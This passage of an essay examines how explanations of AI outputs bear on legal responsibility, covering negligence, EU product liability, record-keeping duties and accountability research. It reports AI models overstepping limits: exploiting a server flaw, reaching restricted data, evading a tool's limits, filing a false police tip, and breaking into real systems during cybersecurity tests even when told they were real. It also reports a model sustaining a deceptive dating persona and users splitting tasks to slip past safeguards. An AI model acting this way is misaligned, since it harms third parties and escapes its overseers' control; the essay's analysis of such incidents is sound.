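The evidence for the third part is indirect. Developers received more blame when the explanation revealed discrimination, which gives them a motive to hide it. They received about as much blame after a harmless explanation as after none, so volunteering a harmless explanation would not reduce their blame. But if the law requires an explanation, a developer could avoid the extra blame by choosing a harmless one.

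All three experiments used short, invented stories with explanations of about a sentence, and participants had no personal stake in the outcome. Someone who has lost a job or a flat might react differently, and a longer explanation in conversation might make a system seem more like an agent. The experiments measured whom people blame, but a court has to decide who deserves blame, which requires facts that the participants never received.

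### Dividing responsibility for a wrong credit score

The lender correctly told the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. The missed payment was on someone else's debt, which could have got onto her file in several ways, and the explanation doesn't show which of them happened or who was responsible.

The explanation would be the same in each of three possible cases, although responsibility would differ. In the first, a clerk at the phone company selected the applicant by mistake and sent her address and date of birth with the debt, so the other two companies had no sign of the error. Here the phone company seems mainly responsible. In the second, the phone company sent the right date of birth, but the scoring firm ignored it and matched the files by name alone, so the scoring firm seems mainly responsible. In the third, the applicant had already told the lender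 that the debt was not hers, and the lender refused her without checking. The lender then bears a large share of the responsibility, whoever made the original mistake.

To divide responsibility, a court or regulator would need to settle several questions:

| Question | Where the answer would come from | Does the explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the entry lead to the refusal? | Running the model again without it | Yes |
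| Who linked the debt to the wrong person? | Records of what the phone company sent and how the scoring firm matched it | No |
| Who knew, or had reason to suspect, that the entry was wrong? | Earlier complaints, known error rates and messages between the companies | No |
| Who could have checked it? | The information, time and authority that each company's staff had | No |
| Whose duty was it to check? | The law, the companies' contracts and ordinary standards of care | No |
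| Who decided that one entry could settle the matter? | The scoring firm's design records and the lender's rules | In part: it reveals the entry's effect but not who approved it |

The explanation could be relevant to the third question in one situation, where a loan officer received it before refusing her and so knew that the refusal depended on a single missed payment. That might have been a good reason to ask her about the payment, particularly if a phone call would have taken two minutes. But the court could not learn from the explanation alone when the officer saw it, or whether the lender let its staff make such calls.

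No fact about the model can settle who had a duty to check. The scoring firm might say that the phone company had promised accurate data, and the lender might say that it had paid for a reliable score. A court could accept either defence or decide that each company should have made its own checks.

The explanation still helps the applicant, because it shows which entry to ask about and therefore which company's records to check first.

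## Who answers for a misuse the developer could not anticipate?

In the case of the wrong credit score, all three companies knew what the score was for. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, knows much less about how people will use it. If someone uses the model to cause harm, the developer may say that it could not have anticipated this. Sometimes that is a good defence, but an explanation of the model's output is rarely enough to show whether the developer could have anticipated the misuse.

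### Misuse, unintended purposes and unrequested behaviour

A scoring firm chooses its system's task and can list the ways that task might go wrong, but users choose what to do with a general-purpose model, and a harmful request can look exactly like a harmless one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of biology, where the same information can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Even the person asking may not know which purpose the information will serve. Thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

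Other users hide their purpose by dividing up the work. Anthropic's Claude models refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split its projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development.

The same report describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people customers met on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who could make video calls to reassure anyone who had doubts.

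The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for any roleplay or companionship app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. An explanation of one message would probably have seemed innocent, because the model wrote something affectionate to match the affectionate character described in its instructions.

A deployer can also use a system outside its intended purpose without meaning any harm. Suppose a company sells a language model for summarising letters, and a lender uses it to recommend which loan applicants to refuse. Nobody tested the model for judging applicants, and it may do this badly even if it summarises well. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider, the Act's word for the developer. The original developer must still cooperate and share information,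 unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

Sometimes a model does something nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data a website had restricted, and getting around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

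On 18 July 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in a form to say that it might have information about one of the murders. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

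Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it could not blame a customer.

### What a perfect explanation leaves open

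The argument that explanations cannot settle such cases goes as follows:

1. An explanation of an output shows how a model got from an input to that output.
2. A developer is at fault for a harm only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution against a risk that it knew about or should have known about.
3. What the developer knew, what it should have known and which precautions were reasonable are facts about people and their situation before the harm.
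4. Even a complete and faithful explanation of the output can therefore leave open whether the developer was at fault.

Two sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026 come close to a real experiment on this argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

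In the other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

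Suppose researchers traced the models' calculations in both sets of tests and found that each time the model kept pursuing its target and treated a real server as part of the exercise. The traces would not show that one connection was accidental and the other deliberate. To judge the two cases, an investigator would need to know who had agreed to check the accidental connection and, for the deliberate one, what AISI's staff had reason to expect from a model like this one.

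The models' behaviour might be excused if they believed nothing was real. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This result is a strong reason to change the model, but it does not settle whether Anthropic or its partner should have noticed the connection.

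The third premise needs qualifying, because an explanation can also be evidence of what a developer could have known. In a few of the dating conversations that Anthropic sampled, including when a person disclosed a serious illness, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. If the company could have searched that reasoning while the apps were running, a warning was available. Whether missing it was careless depends on how practical such a search was and whether it was anyone's job.

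An explanation given after the harm can mislead a court about fault. In experiments from the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged the outcome more predictable than people who did not. A clear, step-by-step account of why a model failed may likewise make the failure seem more predictable, because each step seems obvious once it has been pointed out.

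### Can understanding a model make more harms foreseeable?

The argument is weaker against explanations that developers obtain before release. If researchers find that a model can help with a dangerous task, its developer can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen this. Better methods would also make it reasonable to expect developers to look for such abilities. XAI could then affect who is at fault, even if explaining a harmful output afterwards could not.

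European product law gives developers some reason to do this work. Fresz and colleagues argue that safety and liability law concerns the entire model, so explaining the model's general behavior is more useful than explaining one decision. They also find that current methods do not fully meet the law's needs, especially because explanations may misdescribe the model and rarely come with a reliable estimate of that risk.

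The 2026 incidents suggest that what a developer knew beforehand matters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes its testing incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. It had already described both problems in system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic could hardly have predicted which server a model would enter, but it knew its models were prone to this sort of behaviour.

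Ordinary testing can provide the same warning, though. A developer that sees a model break out of a practice network learns of the danger even if no one can explain how the model did it. Explanations are most useful when a tendency has not yet appeared in the model's behaviour, or when engineers need to know whether a fix removed the tendency or only hid it.

Knowing what a model can do is also less useful for anticipating misuse when the dangerous ability is ordinary. Researchers could have understood perfectly how Claude writes an affectionate message without learning that a studio would use such messages to deceive lonely people, because learning that would have required studying the studio.

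Holding developers at fault only for dangers they had discovered could also discourage research, because a company could protect itself by not looking. Making developers responsible for what they *should* have known removes much of that advantage, but courts must then decide how thoroughly a careful developer would have examined its model.

### What it means to be unable to anticipate a use

It is easy to describe any harm in so much detail that nobody could have predicted it. Nobody at Anthropic could have foreseen that a model would claim to have information about a particular murder in Philadelphia. But anyone who sends software to carry out tasks on random webpages can expect that some pages will contain forms, and that some of those forms will go to people who take them seriously.

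Courts drew a similar distinction long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned one of them badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a lamp could foreseeably burn a child, even if nobody would have expected an explosion.

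The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm. If the description is "someone will use this model to hurt someone", every harm is foreseeable and "foreseeable" means nothing. A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough for the developer to act on. "Someone will use the model to run fake romances for money" passes, because a developer could look for thousands of dating conversations that lead back to the same customer. Anthropic also reported a related case in 2025, in which someone offered a service that wrote dating messages for scammers.

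Ignorance is a poor excuse when it results from the person's own earlier failure, as when John threw away the treadmill's operating booklet unread. Philosophers disagree about which failures count. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to something the person knew was wrong at the time. Most people who neglect to check something do not think they are doing wrong, so on this view few of them deserve blame. Others think John is to blame if he could reasonably have been expected to read the booklet. Their view is closer to how the law treats carelessness, and it applies better to companies, which can fail to set up a check without any employee knowingly doing wrong.

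Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how much a company's knowledge of them can depend on how thoroughly it looks. The company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 test records, and the agent found three incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Automated checks picked out 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic reports finding no other case as serious.

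Anthropic therefore held a record of the January incident for months without knowing what was in it. Anthropic may not have been careless, since it had no particular reason to suspect that test. But a developer that can use software to search 481 million records will find it harder to argue that it had too many to check.

### Answering without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person can have a moral duty to answer for an AI agent's actions even if that person did nothing wrong. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She cannot approve every message without losing the benefit of having an agent. But she can set rules in advance, tell the agent when to stop and ask her, and later check what it did and improve the rules. Because she could take these precautions, she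 owes an answer if the agent sends a student's confidential letter to a journalist.

Baum and colleagues use the term "strict moral answerability" for having to give reasons to the people affected, which does not imply that the person answering deserves blame. This plausibly narrows a responsibility gap, because someone always has to answer, even for actions that nobody foresaw.

They also distinguish several places where oversight can fail. The rules may be incomplete, the agent may receive them in a form that does not capture what people meant, it may break them, or nobody may check the results properly. In the Philadelphia case, the written rules left out forms, and checking failed too, since nobody noticed the tip for weeks. These distinctions are more useful for assigning responsibility than a trace of the model's calculations, because each failure leads to a person with a particular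 job.

Their account fits a user with one agent better than a developer with millions of customers. The developer and the customer both had a chance to take precautions, and the customer knew more about the task. If both must answer for everything, it is still unclear who should repair the harm.

### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" when that use may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Once the postponed rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to estimate the risks of such misuse and take measures against them.

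The definition does not depend on what a particular developer foresaw. A company cannot excuse a misuse by saying it never considered how tired staff might use its hiring software. Because the definition refers to other systems, it also covers some failures that begin when one AI agent passes wrong information to another.

The EU AI Act's approach to misuse works less well for general-purpose models, because it starts from the intended purpose that the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A model for detecting tumours has a clear purpose. But if a model is meant to help with almost any task that involves text, writing love letters for a fake dating app is arguably within its purpose, and only the developer's terms of use make it misuse. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and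 reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things such as public health or safety. A fraud that takes money from 25,000 people may be too small to count as a systemic risk.

### How negligence law treats another person's wrongdoing

In countries that follow English law, a person who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. On his view, it is careless to omit a precaution if

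$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking all form submissions in a series of tests would have cost 2,000 dollars. If a careful person would have estimated a 5 percent chance of a harmful submission and a loss of 100,000 dollars, the expected loss would be 5,000 dollars, and failing to block submissions would be careless. With a 1 percent chance, the expected loss would be only 1,000 dollars, and failing to block them would not be careless. Judges rarely calculate like this, but the formula shows which facts matter. An investigator who knew exactly why the model filled in the form would still not know any of the three numbers. Research before release could improve the estimate of the probability of a harmful submission.

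Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These steps show that precautions were possible, but they do not prove that Anthropic was careless not to take them earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat later improvements as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

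Courts are more reluctant to hold someone liable when another person chose to do the damage. Two British cases show how they decide. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from officers who were supposed to be supervising them and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, because they had control over the offenders and damage to nearby boats was an obvious risk of an escape. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to other buildings. The cinema's owner was not liable, because it had no control over the vandals and did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there.

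A developer that runs a model on its own computers has some of the officers' control, because it can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, as Anthropic did with the dating studio. A developer that lets people download its model can't do this afterwards, so it must take precautions before release. Knowledge also matters. After the 2025 dating case, Anthropic could less easily say than the cinema's owner that it had no warning. That does not make Anthropic negligent, because the studio disguised its access through resellers and the company may have taken every reasonable precaution.

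### Chatbot cases in American courts

Recent lawsuits over chatbots mostly concern harm to the user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence claim and most of her product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

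In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California after their son's suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. In November it argued, among other defences, that any harm resulted from his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use.

The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If that is true, the company had information about the danger during the conversations, and it would be difficult to call the use unforeseeable. To make this argument, the parents need records of what the software detected, who received the warnings and what the company had decided to do about them. They do not need to explain how the model produced each reply.

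### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has applied strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to defective products since 1985, and it has now rewritten the rules for software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to adopt the rules in national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

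The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. This applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet. The developer remains responsible after release for as long as it can supply updates. People who develop free and open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

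An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

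Proving a defect in a black-box model could be almost impossible, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if claimants present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can also require the company to present the disclosed evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

The law also helps claimants through presumptions, which a court accepts as true unless the company disproves them. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to get this help.

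Under the usual rules, the injured person is at a disadvantage if nobody can explain the model. The directive often shifts that disadvantage to the company, which may need an explanation to disprove the presumption. Developers would then have a financial reason to build models they can explain, but also a reason to prefer explanations that favour them.

Companies have several defences. A company may avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from its own software updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It may also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This second defence depends on what science in general could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on the limits of its own research. Member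 states may choose not to allow it.

If a product defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the company still owes the injured person full compensation. For example, a company that leaves a security flaw in its product is no less liable because a hacker exploited it. The injured person would still have to show that the product was defective, and a model is not defective merely because a criminal misused it. A court might ask whether people are entitled to expect safeguards against such misuse, which is close to asking whether the developer should have foreseen it.

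| | Negligence | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | A duty of care, carelessness, harm and a causal link | A defect, damage and a causal link, sometimes with the help of presumptions |
| Where foresight matters | In judging whether the developer took reasonable care | In judging which uses the product should be safe for, and in one of the defences |
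| Misuse by someone else | Often protects the developer, unless guarding against it was part of the developer's duty | Does not reduce what the developer owes if a defect also caused the damage |
| Main use of an explanation | Showing the cause and which precautions might have worked | Helping the developer disprove a presumption |

The directive would help with few of the cases in this section. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Financial losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not count by themselves. The customers of the dating apps mostly lost money, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered cannot claim because only individuals can. The directive also would not help the applicant who lost the flat because of a wrong credit score.

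Claims like those of the two American families fit the directive better, but a company could still point out that it does not treat information as a product. A European court might then have to decide, as the judge in Florida did, whether a claim concerns a badly designed chatbot or only the words it produced.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of the harms that the product rules leave out. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. With that presumption, a rejected job applicant who could show that an employer had ignored its duties would not have had to prove how that failure affected the output.

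The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who suffer discrimination or financial loss therefore depend mostly on national law and on other EU rules, such as those on data protection. They may still have to prove both that the company was careless and that its carelessness affected the output. An explanation of the model could be very useful for proving the effect on the output, but the company is under less pressure to provide one.

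### Should developers pay for harms they could not foresee?

The EU defends strict product liability as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. A developer earns money from every use of its model, including uses nobody planned. It can also spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers through prices or insurance, which the injured person usually cannot do. It seems unfair for that person to bear the whole loss just because everyone involved was careful.

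Making developers pay for harms they could not foresee can still affect what they do. They cannot take precautions against a danger they have not thought of, but they can decide how much effort to put into discovering new dangers, how widely to release a model, and how quickly to stop a use that turns out badly. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can influence such decisions better than negligence. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many products it sells. Strict liability makes it pay for all the harm its products cause, so it also has a reason to sell fewer of the dangerous ones.

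The arguments against strict liability are strongest where another person deliberately misused the model. The dating studio knew what it was doing and could have stopped at any time, while Anthropic could see only part of the scheme. If developers had to pay for every crime committed with their models, they might refuse many legitimate requests, especially in fields such as biology where harmful and useful work look alike. Small companies might be unable to buy insurance because insurers have little past data to estimate the risk from. Customers might also take less care if they expected the developer to pay.

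These objections are better reasons to limit strict liability than to abandon it. Strict liability is most reasonable when a model causes harm without anyone misusing it, as in the cybersecurity tests, because the developer made the model and no third party's wrongdoing contributed to the harm. It is less reasonable when a user made elaborate efforts to deceive the developer. Uses such as the lender's summarising tool fall between these cases. There, the deployer chose the task and should probably pay first, unless the developer encouraged that use or knew it was common.

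Strict liability also has a drawback for accountability. A company that must pay regardless of fault has less need to defend its conduct, and it can often settle a claim without disclosing what it knew. The injured person gets money, but the public may never find out whether the company ignored a warning.

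## What assigns responsibility where explanations cannot?

To decide whether a company ignored a warning, an investigator needs evidence of what people at the company did, but the company that must answer for a decision may not have that evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this problem. An automated decision usually comes from a chain of data sources, models, software services and business rules, and different organisations often control different parts of it. European law is getting better at identifying which organisation has to explain the decision, but that organisation often lacks the records needed to reconstruct it.

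Suppose a lender rents a language model from another company to assess loan applications. The lender's software may save every application and answer, but according to Piernot, such logs often leave out the model's version, its instructions, the documents it looked up and the cut-offs that turned its answer into a decision. If an applicant is refused in June, the supplier replaces the model in July and the applicant asks about the refusal in October, the lender may be unable to tell which version assessed her. XAI methods cannot supply the missing information, because SHAP and counterfactuals both require running the same model again.

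### Evidence about what people did

An event log records what a system and its users did and when, so it helps establish the sequence of events. In the case of the stranger's phone debt, a log might show that a loan officer opened the applicant's file at 10:02 and refused her at 10:03. The officer could hardly have checked the debt in that time. But the log would not show whether the officer was careless or was following a manager's orders to spend one minute on each file.

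Technical documentation helps establish what a developer knew and intended before release. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short public version, called a model card, in 2019. It lists a model's intended uses, the uses to avoid and how well the model works for different groups of people. If the card for a letter-summarising model warns against using it to judge loan applicants, a lender that does so anyway has a poor excuse. If the developer's tests revealed the problem and the card left it out, the developer bears much more responsibility. Developers write their own cards, so an investigator has to compare them with the test results.

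Records of who approved what are the most direct remedy for the problem of many hands. They can show who approved a system for use, who could have stopped it, and who gave an AI agent access to a bank account or a server. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on language models often call for human oversight without saying which person should review the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. An organisation that also fails to specify these things may find, after a harm, that each employee thought someone else was checking. A signature does not prove that anyone took care, though. If a manager approved 200 files in an afternoon, a court may learn more from the times of those approvals than from the signatures.

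Incident reports help establish what an organisation, and others like it, should have known from the date of publication. AISI published its report on Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in cybersecurity tests on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, alongside an independent report from the institute. After August, anyone who ran similar tests with live internet access had a warning. Such reports are limited because somebody first has to notice the incident and be willing to publish it.

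An outside audit tests whether an organisation's account of itself is true, and preparing for one can help before the auditors have read anything. Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it found records that its first search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. The company might not have looked again if it had not been preparing for an outsider.

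### The AI Act's duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act will require much of this evidence for high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment, once the postponed rules apply in December 2027.

| Evidence | What the Act requires | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system automatically records events that help people spot risks and monitor how it works | Developer and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
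| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | A description of the system's purpose, data, main design choices and the reasons for them, with dated test reports signed by the people responsible | Developer keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Responsibilities (Articles 17 and 26) | A written account of what managers and staff are responsible for, and human overseers with the training and authority to do the job | Developer for the written account, deployer for the overseers |
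| Serious incidents (Article 73) | A report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident and sooner after a death | Developer |

The signed test reports are valuable because they connect a result to a named person whom a regulator can question. The rules on logs are weaker, because the Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched and who verified the match. The developer of a credit model has much more freedom to decide which events to log, so the omissions Piernot describes could continue.

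Six months is also short compared with the time a complaint can take. The data protection commissioner of Hesse took 20 months to reject OQ's complaint, and OQ went to court only after that. If an applicant followed the same route, the lender could have deleted the logs by then, unless another law, such as a banking rule, required it to keep them longer. The Act also gives her no general right to read them. Regulators can demand logs and documentation, and courts can sometimes order a company to disclose evidence, but the affected person usually has to rely on one of them to obtain it.

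### The Accountability Horizon

Records are harder to interpret when people and AI agents keep influencing each other. In one example from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a diagnostic model passes its conclusions to a second model that recommends treatment. A doctor reviews the recommendation and sends corrections back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga set out a mathematical proof that in some loops like this one, nobody can divide responsibility for the outcome in an acceptable way. They require four things of an acceptable division:

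1. Only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 100 percent.

The proof requires a measure of each AI agent's autonomy. Autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, with both expressed as fractions. For the model that recommends treatment, these are 0.25 and 0.70, so its autonomy is 0.175.

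Some outcomes, according to the paper, depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share. Nobody can fully predict an autonomous agent, so none of them could have given such an outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. If the loop has *n* members, their shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than the required total of 1 whenever

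$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

In a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.70, each member can bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 90 percent, and at least 10 percent is left unassigned.

The theorem applies only under certain conditions, and several of them are doubtful in practice.

| Condition | Does it hold in practice? |
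|---|---|
| People and AI agents influence each other in a loop | Often, for example when an agent revises its work after comments, but not when a person simply reviews a finished output |
| Each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following people and acting on its own | A reasonable simplification, but the paper does not measure the mixture in any working system |
| Adjustments around the loop die down until the group settles into a stable state | Uncertain, since automated traders, for example, can amplify each other's moves |
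| Those who affect an outcome, and only they, can foresee it to some degree | Doubtful, because people sometimes cause harm that they had no idea was possible |
| Some outcomes depend only on members of the loop | Rarely, because a developer trained the agents and a manager decided to connect them |
| Every AI agent in the loop is above the autonomy threshold | Not in any of the paper's three worked examples |

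The hospital in the example is far below the threshold. A group of trading agents comes close, at 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667, and crosses it only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the agents' autonomy to imagine a future system. The third example, in which officials review AI-written policy drafts, has no loop. All the autonomy figures are invented. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these tests check only whether the model is internally consistent.

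The second requirement causes much of the trouble, with or without AI. Suppose a driver runs a red light, taking a 1 percent chance of killing someone, and a pedestrian dies. Under this requirement, the driver could bear at most 1 percent of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the other 99 percent. Courts do not reason like this, because taking a small risk can still be careless.

The limit on what the members can foresee also cannot hold in general. Suppose a loop of agents and doctors decides whether a patient gets a ventilator. A doctor who knows nothing about the agents' plans must give at least one of the two outcomes a probability of 50 percent or more, because the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. With Λ at 0.70, the theorem would limit each to 30 percent.

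Even a sound version of the theorem would concern shares of responsibility, not who has to answer. In many countries, a court can make each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, so their liabilities add up to far more than 100 percent. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible together. Their model does give explanations a modest role, because an explanation that helps a supervisor predict an agent's behavior beforehand lowers the agent's autonomy and can bring the group back under the threshold.

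### Tracing causes with AUDITA

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) starts from the records instead. It describes a system for groups of robots and AI agents whose makers and owners may blame each other after an accident. Each agent digitally signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

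After an accident, AUDITA discards any command whose effects did not reach the accident. It then reruns the events, leaving out one remaining command at a time, to see whether the accident still happens. If either of two commands alone would have been enough to cause it, each gets a responsibility score of one half. Failing to send a command, such as an order to stop, can also count as a cause. Finally, AUDITA checks whether each participant broke a duty registered in advance. A robot that accurately passed on a bad instruction can therefore be part of the cause without being at fault.

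Du and Chen first tested AUDITA on teams of language models that solved school maths problems, in three sets of 480 cases. Three models worked on each problem, another combined their answers, and others planned and checked the work. The measure of error was the total difference between the responsibility scores a method gave and the correct ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
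| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| AUDITA, without seeing the right answers to the maths problems | 0.159 |

Shapley values had a lower error than AUDITA when the team used the weakest model (0.041 compared with 0.111). Unexpectedly, in at least 95 percent of the failures, the model that made the mistake shared responsibility with the one that should have caught it while combining the answers. A method that assigns responsibility to only one model would therefore nearly always miss the other.

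The second test used more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents, with patterns from 42 public accident records. AUDITA got every responsibility score right. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while language models used as judges assigned blame in every case, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". This is a good reason not to let a language model assign blame from a log alone.

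Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of causes and duties that AUDITA applies, so its perfect score shows only that the software applies the theory properly, not that a court would agree with it. AUDITA's guarantees also assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between participants passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. A lender that rents its model over the internet usually cannot rerun it exactly, and then AUDITA can offer only statistical evidence. Two robots moving the same crate can influence each other without sending a message.

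The registered duties affect the verdict on who was culpable at least as much as the record of events does. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only the duties, the verdict changed in 69.8 percent of cases. A factory owner that writes the duties could therefore protect itself without altering the logs. Du and Chen intend the verdict as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, who can ask whether the duties were reasonable.

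AUDITA does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because its scores are not shares of a fixed total. An agent that makes an error and another that should have stopped the error can both get the highest score. This is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame, since a careless nurse is no less careless because a doctor was careless too. But if AUDITA finds that software broke its duty, a court still needs the approval records to learn who put that software in charge.

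### Seeing a system and governing it

All these records make organisations more transparent. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people expect too much of transparency in general. The ideal of transparency assumes that if people can see a system, they will understand it, and that if they understand it, they will be able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford list ten ways this can go wrong.

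People may see a problem and have no power to change it, as with the consumers who complained about SCHUFA's public formula. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information, which suits people with time and education. An organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Systems also change, so a document may describe one that no longer exists. Making wider records available does not remove these difficulties, since a person cannot read Anthropic's 481 million test records any more than the parameters of its models.

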